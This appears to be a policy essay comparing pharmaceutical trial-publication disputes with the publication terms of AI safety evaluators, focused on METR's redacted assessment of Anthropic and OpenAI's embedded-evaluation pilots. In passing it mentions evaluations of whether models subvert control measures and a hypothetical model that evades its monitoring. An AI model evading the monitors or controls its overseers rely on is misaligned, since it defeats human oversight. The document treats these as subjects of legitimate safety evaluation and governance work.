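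The main evidence that readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate was 1.4 times.

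A sceptic with only the public evidence could therefore argue that the speed-up is small. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, which presumably helps explain why most of the team settled on a figure near two. They may well be right, but readers cannot check how the unpublished evidence supports that figure.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. When people who have seen the evidence are unsure what it means, other specialists need to see it too. Readers would have lost little by taking METR's word for it if the hidden figures had all clearly supported one conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

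Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made a similar argument before the assessment appeared, though she stressed that she spoke only for herself. She argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Accountants can vouch for a company's books partly because they broadly agree on how to count money, but evaluators of AI risk don't yet have that kind of agreement, so their readers need more of the underlying evidence.

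The published evaluation omits the estimates of algorithmic progress but includes some much weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's chat system, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average was about 12 times. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence.

### What the access did reveal

The public still learned something from METR's access. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks from its models and acknowledged in it that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the company's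 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public version was accurate on Anthropic's central estimate, but it was more reassuring than the private version, and only someone who had read both could have noticed the difference.

In a separate review of the August report, also published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic did not block publication of this unwelcome finding about a safety commitment.

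### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy on scaling up its models, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

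Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and it is not only commercial. A rival would learn where to spend its money from an account of which bottlenecks slow Anthropic down. If the danger is that AI progress is too fast, publishing advice on speeding it up could make the danger worse. It is less obvious how much a rival would learn from a single overall estimate of algorithmic progress, though it might learn that a line of research is worth pursuing. METR recorded Anthropic's reason but did not endorse it, and outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

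The reason does less to justify withholding the evidence from people who would keep it confidential. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company continued to assess.

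Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He acknowledged the case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because a confidential copy would not go to Anthropic's competitors. The company could reasonably worry about leaks. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to those models by codename. A parliamentary committee may not have comparable precautions. But the risk of leaks is a reason to agree on precautions, and Anthropic's letter did not propose any.

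Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions if the alternative was no report, but supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

### What the companies had promised

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it says companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much weaker, because a company could keep it and still control everything its evaluators published.

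Amodei's promise was a large change from the terms METR was used to. On 1 September, METR had published its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own report on the model, under an agreement that gave the company editorial control. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then signed off on the final text.

The details were hard to negotiate. Reuters' anonymous sources said companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Another source said the information a company most wants to protect is sometimes the information people need to judge a model's risk, a problem these precautions can't solve. Anthropic's rate of progress, for example, is both a warning sign and a trade secret.

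On 14 October, the day after the Reuters story, METR published its principles for assessing risk. They included the right to disclose whether a developer had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and METR later used both rights in its redaction statement. Under the terms Anthropic announced a day later, METR's team would have employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but would have no veto, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported.

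Anthropic kept its promise not to veto the report. METR published its conclusions, including some the company might not have wanted published, and used both rights in its principles. METR can use those rights to tell readers how much is missing, but not to limit how much a developer removes.

Amodei's promise about key findings is harder to reconcile with what happened. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, METR wrote that some of the "key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". Anthropic could reply that the key findings are the conclusions, which METR published freely, but METR used the term for the findings that informed its conclusions.

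The redactions are also hard to call narrow, because they covered most of the best evidence, even if Anthropic removed only what could help competitors. The timing partly excuses Anthropic. METR began work in August, so the two sides probably agreed on the right to redact before Amodei made his promise. But Anthropic almost certainly decided what to remove after the promise, since the assessment covers October, and nothing obliged the company to redact so much.

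### Two other sets of terms

METR studied four companies' internal models in February and March 2026 for its Frontier Risk Report, which followed different rules. The pilot that OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed on in November also has different rules.

| | Frontier Risk Report | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer block the report? | No, but it could leave the project early without anyone knowing | No | No |
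| What can it keep out? | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | It can request redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models may appear |
| What can the evaluator disclose about redactions? | METR noted them only if it judged them highly relevant | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

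For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. It sent them a courtesy draft one week before publication and made minor changes in response, to correct errors or add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

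The weakest part was that any company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had taken part. A reader can't know whether a fifth company started and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. Such a withdrawal would bias the record in the same way as an unpublished trial, even though nobody had suppressed a report.

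METR openly acknowledged other compromises. It relied on good relationships with the companies, and this affected which redactions it contested. It left out some supporting details without noting the omission because it did not think they affected its conclusions about risk. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice. It is more worrying that an evaluator would hesitate to contest redactions to protect a relationship, although METR stood by its conclusions.

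Redaction counts alone are a poor way to compare the openness of the spring report and the November assessment. The spring report had fewer redactions, and METR could state that no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. But in the autumn METR saw far more of how Anthropic trains its models, and an evaluator who sees more secrets will have more to leave out. A developer could avoid redactions altogether by never showing the evaluator anything sensitive.

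OpenAI announced its terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in more detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff but does not pay them. Transluce has editorial control apart from the redactions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same ban would have kept much of METR's assessment of Anthropic from being published, because it relied heavily on data from unreleased models.

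In other ways, Transluce got more from OpenAI than METR has described getting from Anthropic. It will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so at least one group besides OpenAI's managers can compare them with the public report, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

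These terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. On 12 September he pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the terms plausibly met the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. He still welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run one.

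Apollo Research had planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo described its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was complaining publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

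Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. If Apollo is right, its freedom to publish may be of little use, because it could finish the pilot without enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Kahn's team would have had the same problem in the Remune trial if it had not already held the interim data. But Apollo could at least object while OpenAI still had time to widen the access.

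### Whether METR is independent enough

Even good terms depend on an evaluator who is willing to use them. In September, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges cited METR's own disclosure as evidence of its closeness to AI companies: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, and it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thought the same standard would probably rule METR out.

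In November, METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It states on its website that developers have provided tokens for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so it depends on them for more than permission to test their models.

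Disclosing METR's conflicts of interest lets readers discount its judgment, but it does not remove the conflicts. Disclosure matters more here than in an ordinary study because Anthropic's redactions left readers heavily dependent on that judgment.

METR's record is some evidence against Gyges's view. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It even pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which an evaluator anxious to please the company would probably have left out.

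The November assessment was an easier test of METR's independence because its main finding suited Anthropic's public position well. Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and White wrote to Parliament that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Knoll, by contrast, stood to lose sales if Dong's paper appeared. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would use its right to redact if a finding threatened a product launch.

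Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor for writing a critical report. METR works at Anthropic only as long as the company wants it there.

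## What the trial disputes share with AI evaluation, and where they differ

Apotex could end Olivieri's main trial whenever it chose, much as Anthropic can end METR's access. The companies in the other disputes used different powers, and the results reached the public by different routes.

| Case | Who held the data | What the company used | Delay or loss | Who backed the researcher | What brought the results out |
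|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthroid | Researchers and company | Consent clause | More than six years | The university, until it feared a lawsuit | A newspaper and the FDA |
| Deferiprone | Researchers and company | Ending the trials, legal threats | Full paper more than two years after the first threat | The ethics board, a doctors' defence organisation, later CAUT | The ethics board's order and Olivieri's refusal to wait |
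| Remune | Company, though researchers had interim data | Withholding data, then arbitration | Final data missing from the paper | The university | A right to publish, used with the interim data |
| Paroxetine | Company | Choosing which trials to publish | Two of three trials in depressed young people kept out of journals | Nobody, as no researcher objected publicly | Regulators and a state lawsuit |
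| METR at Anthropic | Company | Right to redact | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | A parliamentary committee chair, after publication | METR's right to publish, for the conclusions only |

### What the cases have in common

Drug companies often had a say in who tested their products. Flint approached Dong after she had recommended Synthroid in print, and Rennie warned in *Thyroid Storm* that companies can pick researchers whose past results favoured them and still get an unwelcome answer. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts worry about how this affects independence. Dong's case suggests that a company's first choice of researcher matters less than its later decision about whether to work with her again, because Flint couldn't make an honest researcher find what it wanted.

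The stakes also tended to rise just as the results came in. Boots was looking for a buyer when Dong was about to publish, and the Immune Response Corporation sold new shares soon after it received Kahn's draft. Anthropic and OpenAI have been negotiating with evaluators ahead of possible stock market listings, at which they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations, according to Reuters. The timing is only partly coincidence, because results from a late trial arrive when a product is close to earning money, which is also when investors and buyers take an interest. A company that agreed to generous terms two years earlier may well regret them by then.

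In three of the four drug cases, somebody outside the contract helped get the results out. Remune is the exception, since Kahn's team had the right to publish and enough data to do so. But these four disputes aren't a fair sample, because nobody hears about a dispute if the company and the researcher settle it quietly under their contract or the researcher gives up. The cases therefore can't show how often a good contract is enough. They are better evidence that when a contract fails, the researcher needs help from somebody with power of their own, such as a regulator or a court.

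### Differences that affect the remedies

Publishing some AI findings would help attackers or rivals. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might produce usable instructions, and Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A drug company can usually keep its manufacturing process secret without hiding whether the drug works. In AI, the figures a developer wants to keep secret are often also the evidence, so the journals' rule that a sponsor may not obstruct publication of the full results can't be applied unchanged. Evaluators will have to accept some redaction, and somebody other than the developer needs to check what is removed.

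AI models also change much faster than drugs. Paroxetine was the same molecule in 2015 as in 1994, so Le Noury's reanalysis of an old trial could still help doctors. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that further training, or new software built around a model, can change its risks after testing. This makes it hard even to decide when a model counts as a new product.

In-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles, a lesson one evaluator drew from a randomised trial (METR, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That didn't settle whether AI could help a novice do the laboratory work, so the evaluator spent the summer testing this in the trial. The lessons from it appeared the following February.

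A 60-day review window matters little for a drug that will be on sale for 20 years, but it takes up two thirds of a model's life if the developer replaces the model every 90 days. The year that American law allows for posting trial results would be longer than that model's whole life. Findings about how a developer tests or monitors its models should stay useful for longer than findings about one model, so a delay would reduce their value less.

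Olivieri's best argument was that her patients had agreed to take deferiprone based on what she had told them, but most AI evaluations have no enrolled patients. Even in a study that needs volunteers, such as the laboratory trial, the main danger is to other people. The public bears that risk without having consented to it and can't withdraw. This arguably strengthens the case for disclosure, but it also leaves no ethics board that could order it. A duty to warn would have to specify who receives the warning, probably a government body.

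AI models can also pose risks before they go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little chance that anyone will take and use it, whereas someone could steal an unreleased AI model. Developers also use unreleased models in their own work, so the excuse for delaying results on unapproved drugs doesn't apply to a model that a developer's staff already use every day.

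There are few AI evaluators, and they depend on the same handful of companies for continued access. METR names five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments. Medicine had a milder version of this problem. Rennie suspected that some of Dong's colleagues worried that her stand would drive sponsors to friendlier universities, and he had trouble finding thyroid experts to review her paper who had no financial ties to Synthroid's maker. But Dong could have a career without Knoll, while METR can't study Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's cooperation. That gives METR a reason to be lenient about redactions, as it was in the spring.

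A right that an evaluator has to fight for each time is therefore worth less than one that takes effect automatically. The shortage of evaluators also makes some precautions harder to justify. For instance, barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once would reduce leaks but leave fewer people able to compare developers.

Most evaluators also lack a university or tenure to protect them. UCSF stood behind Kahn, but a claim like the one he faced could ruin a small nonprofit. Universities don't always protect their researchers, though, as the Dong and Olivieri cases show, and independence has an advantage. METR signs its own agreements, so it can refuse a bad clause before its staff start work. It may need outside money for lawyers, because a right to publish is of little use to an organisation that can't afford to defend itself in court.

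No regulator holds a file of AI test results like the FDA's file of drug trial results. According to the AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, drug developers must submit large amounts of internal documentation to the FDA, which reformats it for the public. Turner's team needed the FDA's file to count the unpublished antidepressant trials. Nobody could make a similar count of unpublished AI tests, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers might not document some of their internal tests at all.

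The gap in staff is just as large. Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors, and Carpenter and Ezell cite official figures showing that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. METR had fewer than three full-time staff at Anthropic.

### Published arguments for and against the comparison

Most writers who compare AI with medicine ask whether AI needs a regulator like the FDA, not what evaluators may publish. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that checks before release are more consistent than dealing with problems one at a time afterwards, and that regulators should test whether AI systems work, not only whether they are dangerous. The institute doesn't treat the FDA as an ideal, and it acknowledges that regulatory hurdles can hinder competition.

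Its most relevant argument is that drug companies invested in research and documentation because the law made them. Before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was as opaque as the AI industry is now. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* draws on the same history. In 1916 government chemists tested a "snake oil" liniment sold by Clark Stanley and found that it was mostly mineral oil. The case matters for AI evaluation because someone other than the seller ran the test. Stanley paid a $20 fine, so the early regulator's penalties did little to deter companies.

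*Certified Safe* (2024) also argues for seriously considering *approval regulation*, in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Anderljung and colleagues, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, suggest requiring a government licence to deploy the most advanced models and possibly to develop them. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against licensing.

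Carpenter and Ezell explain why the comparison may fail. Approval regulation works for drugs partly because a regulator can identify the product, knows which harms to look for and can see that a company is running a trial. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar risk with established ways to measure it. AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined yet, and a model might behave well in a test but not afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not yet hold for AI, though they don't rule it out. The AI Now Institute is more sympathetic to regulation but agrees that drug regulators have the easier job, because they can test a drug against an agreed end point.

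These are good objections to a licence, but they are much weaker against a right to publish. A regulator needs a threshold to refuse a product, but an evaluator can report a worrying result without one. If anything, unreliable tests are a reason to publish more of the evidence, as Cotra argued.

Carpenter and Ezell also caution against idealising medicine. Companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had committed to run 85 studies after approval, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 (31%) of those commitments. A regulator that can block a product before sale may still struggle to get results afterwards.

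The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the White House's existing vetting of advanced models. It says the process kept Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks and delayed an OpenAI model, but nobody outside the process knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato uses this to argue against an FDA for AI. It is also a fairly good argument for publishing test results, because the public learns no more when a government vets models in private than when a company does.

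### Hired investigators and invited evaluators

A company can't sell a new drug without trials, so it has to find somebody to run them. An AI developer can often manage without an outside evaluator, and METR has to ask for access. This difference in bargaining power is the most serious objection to using the trial disputes as a precedent. If evaluators demand the publication rights that medical editors wanted, developers may turn them away, and the public would learn less than it does from a redacted report.

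The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Olivieri's team sought out a company sponsor, and Flint didn't need Dong's study to keep selling Synthroid. And some AI evaluators are hired by the companies they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

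Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. If this applies to Accenture, Anthropic both pays the evaluator and must approve its report, which is close to the arrangement that constrained Dong. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the redactions in METR's November assessment.

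Developers also benefit from being evaluated, since they would struggle to keep their public promises of outside assessment if no credible evaluator accepted the terms. But this gives evaluators far less leverage than a legal requirement would. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that safety testing and quality assurance make up 50 to 90% of the cost of developing a drug. This wide range is only a rough guide, but companies would be unlikely to spend nearly that much if they could sell drugs without the tests.

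The objection does weaken the evaluator's claim to the underlying data. Kahn's team had a strong claim to the full Remune dataset because it had helped to run the trial. But many of the records METR read were ones Anthropic had made for its own purposes, so it is harder to argue that METR was entitled to them or that it may publish them all.

The argument against letting an interested company choose which findings appear still applies to AI evaluation, because it doesn't depend on who approached whom. Whether the evaluator was hired or invited, a reader of an edited report can't tell if the missing evidence would have changed the conclusion. The same reasoning supports fixing publication terms before the results are known and telling readers what is missing. Evaluators will find these terms harder to get than hired investigators would, because a developer that dislikes the terms can still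 refuse access.

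## Which publication terms from clinical trials fit AI evaluator contracts

An evaluator that a developer can turn away has to decide which terms are worth insisting on. The trial disputes suggest eight.

| Term | Verdict for AI | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|
| No consent clause | Fits | None |
| Contract terms published with the report | Fits | None |
| Fixed review window, then automatic publication | Fits with changes | Days instead of months |
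| Closed list of grounds for redaction | Fits with changes | Grounds wider than patents, and a check on their use |
| Evaluator's own data access and analysis | Fits with changes | Access to the evidence for agreed claims |
| Duty-to-warn exception | Fits with changes | Warnings go to a government body |
| Central screening of contracts | Fits with changes | An office that several evaluators share |
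| Legal defence by the employer | Does not fit | A promise not to sue, and a shared fund |

### Consent clauses and published terms

Consent clauses have already appeared in AI evaluation. METR (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June, opens with a note on independence. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A lawyer may have good reason to check a draft for secrets, but a communications team protects the company's reputation, and concern for reputation should not influence whether a finding is published.

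In return, OpenAI let METR test a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But a developer can protect such material by redacting particular passages, without a veto over the whole report. By November OpenAI had agreed to let four evaluators publish independently, subject to redactions, so it evidently doesn't need a veto.

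The note also shows why the terms should appear with the report. Without the note, most readers would have assumed that METR alone had decided what to publish, and readers of drug trial reports had the same problem.

Apollo Research has a right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI, which it calls "meta-transparency". This helps, but publishing the contract clauses themselves would be better. Apollo and OpenAI now disagree about how much of OpenAI's training the pilot was supposed to cover, and outsiders could probably settle that quickly if they had the wording. An agreement may contain security arrangements that should stay private, but the clauses on scope, review and redaction reveal almost nothing about the model. Publishing them is probably the easiest of the eight terms for a developer to accept.

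### A review window measured in days

Suppose an evaluator starts work on 11 January 2027 on a model that the developer plans to release six weeks later, on 22 February. On 27 January, the evaluator finds that the model can get past the monitoring meant to catch it misbehaving. The evaluator sends the developer a draft report on 29 January.

| Contract term | First date the evaluator can publish without permission | Timing against the release |
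|---|---|---|
| Consent clause | None | The report may never appear |
| 60-day window | 30 March | 36 days after |
| 7-day window | 5 February | 17 days before |

With a consent clause, the developer can delay a report without refusing consent by asking for more analysis until the launch is over, much as Boots kept raising complaints about Dong's study for four years. A 60-day window guarantees a report, but by then people will have used the model for five weeks without knowing about the problem. With a 7-day window, customers and governments have 17 days before the launch to ask questions, and the developer can postpone the release, fix the monitoring or publish a rebuttal.

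These dates are invented, but real schedules can be tighter. Callahan reports in the news site Forkast that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for release on 26 June 2026 and that it launched on 9 July. If an evaluator had sent OpenAI a draft on 26 June, a 60-day window would have ended on 25 August, nearly seven weeks after the launch. A 7-day window would have ended on 3 July, before the launch.

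A week may be too short for a developer's first look at sensitive material. METR gave companies a week's notice in the spring, but each had already approved which of its secrets could appear. An evaluator could show the developer its evidence as the work goes on, so that disagreements about secrets come up before the draft is written. If one passage would tell attackers how to exploit a flaw, the evaluator could hold it back for another 14 days and publish the rest on time. In the example, that passage would be due on 19 February, three days before the release.

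The developer might also fix the problem in week five and complain that the report describes a model nobody will use. That complaint is fair if the fix works. The evaluator should state which version it tested and test the new one if there is time, but it shouldn't delay publication, because the only evidence at that point that the fix works is the developer's claim.

The evaluator also has to be free to publish when the review window ends, without anyone's approval. If a 7-day review ends with a request for approval, whoever gives that approval can still block publication.

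### Security and trade secrets as grounds for redaction

The ICMJE rule accepted only one reason for restricting publication, which was patent filing. The whole paper can appear once the company has filed its application, so the rule needed to allow only a delay.

The two main reasons for withholding material in AI don't expire in the same way. Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards may stay dangerous for as long as people use the model, and a training method is valuable to its owner only while rivals don't know it. Evaluators therefore have to let developers remove some material as well as delay publication, which the journal editors never had to accept.

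Security can still be a fairly narrow ground for withholding material. UK AISI, the British government's evaluator, summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would be open about the purpose and method of a test but withhold hazardous details, such as datasets on biological or cyber attacks and ways of getting past safeguards. The proposal also cites *data contamination* as a reason to withhold test material. If the questions become public, later models may train on them, and a high score will no longer mean much. An evaluator can usually respect both concerns and still report the result. For example, it can write that a model helped beginners complete seven of ten steps towards a dangerous product, without listing the steps.

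Trade secrets are harder to handle because the information a developer wants to keep secret is often the evaluator's finding. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published an open letter on the terms evaluators should get when they work inside a developer. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would restrict redaction to protecting "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, personal privacy, security and public safety. This closed list is much better than the right Anthropic had in METR's autumn assessment to remove any non-public information. But Anthropic could plausibly describe most of what it removed as critical intellectual property, so the list alone might have changed little.

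Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is the right principle, but it is hard to enforce because a developer that dislikes a finding can nearly always point to something confidential in the evidence for it.

A contract could instead protect some content from redaction. The evaluator could always publish its conclusion, the direction of the evidence and a rough size. If a developer's methods had improved threefold in a year, the developer could hide the exact figure and how it achieved the gain, but the evaluator could still report an improvement of between twofold and fivefold. Rivals would learn a little from this, which a developer may think is too much, but the loss would be smaller than the loss to readers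 who have to take the whole estimate on trust.

Redactions for trade secrets should also end after a fixed time, perhaps a year, unless the developer can show that the material is still valuable. The field moves quickly, so much of it won't be. The Forum asks for a "time-limited redaction process", which seems to limit how long the developer can argue for redactions without setting a date when they end.

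### Checking whether a redaction was justified

The simplest check is a redaction statement like the ones METR puts at the top of its reports. An evaluator can also mark each passage that relies on hidden material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had seen five passages that were missing from the public version, and it tried to mark each place where non-public evidence affected its conclusions. Marking each place is more useful than a single statement at the top because a reader can discount one claim without discounting the rest.

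An evaluator can also review redactions that a developer makes in its own documents. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the full text. A redaction statement needs no third party and places little burden on the developer. But it doesn't limit how much the developer removes, and the evaluator judging the redactions still wants to work with the developer again.

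A contract could let a neutral arbiter overrule the developer. Transluce can already take disputes to a committee, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. A neutral arbiter would have to understand the material, keep it secret and decide within days, and most people who could do that have ties to a developer or an evaluator.

The contract would also have to specify what happens to a withheld passage if the arbiter misses the deadline, and that should depend on why the developer withheld it. A passage withheld for security should stay out until the arbiter rules, because instructions for an attack can't be taken back once they are published. Wrongly releasing a training figure would cost the developer money, but the developer is also the party that gains from delay, so a passage withheld as a trade secret should go in when the deadline passes. Developers would resist this and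 might accept it only if the arbiter had a record of deciding quickly.

The third check is to give a government body a full copy of the report. This would have met most of Byrne's request to Anthropic, and it would let officials compare the two versions. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks and freedom of information requests, through which researchers obtained many of the drug trial documents. A confidential copy also doesn't inform anyone else. Doctors couldn't see the FDA's file on paroxetine, so it didn't help them.

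The three checks work best together. Readers can see from the statement when to be suspicious, an official can use the full copy to check whether they were right, and the arbiter can get the passage restored. If an evaluator can get only one, it should probably be the statement, because it doesn't depend on anyone else doing their job.

### Access to the data, and independent analysis

The medical editors wanted investigators to have the raw data and responsibility for the analysis. Giving evaluators responsibility for the analysis fits AI evaluation well. In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR warned that its estimate of the length of software tasks the model could handle depended heavily on its own analysis choices. A developer making those choices would have had an obvious reason to prefer the ones that gave favorable results.

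The first part needs changing because a trial has one dataset that an investigator can ask for, whereas a developer has years of records that it made for other purposes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to decide which records an evaluator needs. It bases each assessment on specific safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or refute. One of the claims in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls. To test that, Apollo needs training data, and the contract can list which data before anyone knows whether the claim is true. Much like the primary outcome in a trial protocol, the claim also stops either side from changing the question later.

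The evaluator should keep the results of any test it runs itself, within whatever security rules apply, so that the developer can't withhold them as the Immune Response Corporation withheld Kahn's final data. The evaluator should also be free to list what it asked for and didn't get.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is partly sensible, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI decline to attest to a true remark that it finds awkward. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Because that would be embarrassing, OpenAI will probably not decline lightly.

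### Whom an evaluator should be able to warn

An AI evaluator has no patients to warn, and a public warning about an unfixed flaw could help attackers find it. The duty-to-warn exception should therefore let the evaluator immediately warn a government body named in the contract, without the developer's permission. It should also let the evaluator warn the developer's board, because the managers who handle the evaluation may not pass on bad news. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other oversight bodies.

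CAUT's model clause covered both drugs that did harm and drugs that didn't work. An AI version should likewise apply when the evaluator has a reasonable basis for believing that a model could seriously harm people outside the company, or that a safeguard the developer relies on doesn't work. It should also cover models that only the developer's staff use. Under such a clause, the evaluator in the example above could have warned the government on 27 January, whichever review window it had agreed to.

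Some warnings will be wrong, but a wrong warning does much less damage when it goes confidentially to officials than when it is public, so evaluators don't need to wait for proof. Developers that say they want government oversight would also find it awkward to refuse an exception for confidential warnings to officials.

### Screening contracts and paying for lawyers

Dong signed her contract before a university lawyer read it, and Olivieri's ethics board never reviewed hers. Someone outside the research team should read an access agreement before anyone signs it, because people eager to study a new model will find it hard to turn the agreement down. Few evaluators are large enough for a contracts office, but several could share one. The office could keep a template agreement, read each draft and warn members when a developer asks for new terms. This review would only help if the office applied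 adequate standards, since the University of Toronto's policy would probably have allowed Olivieri's clause.

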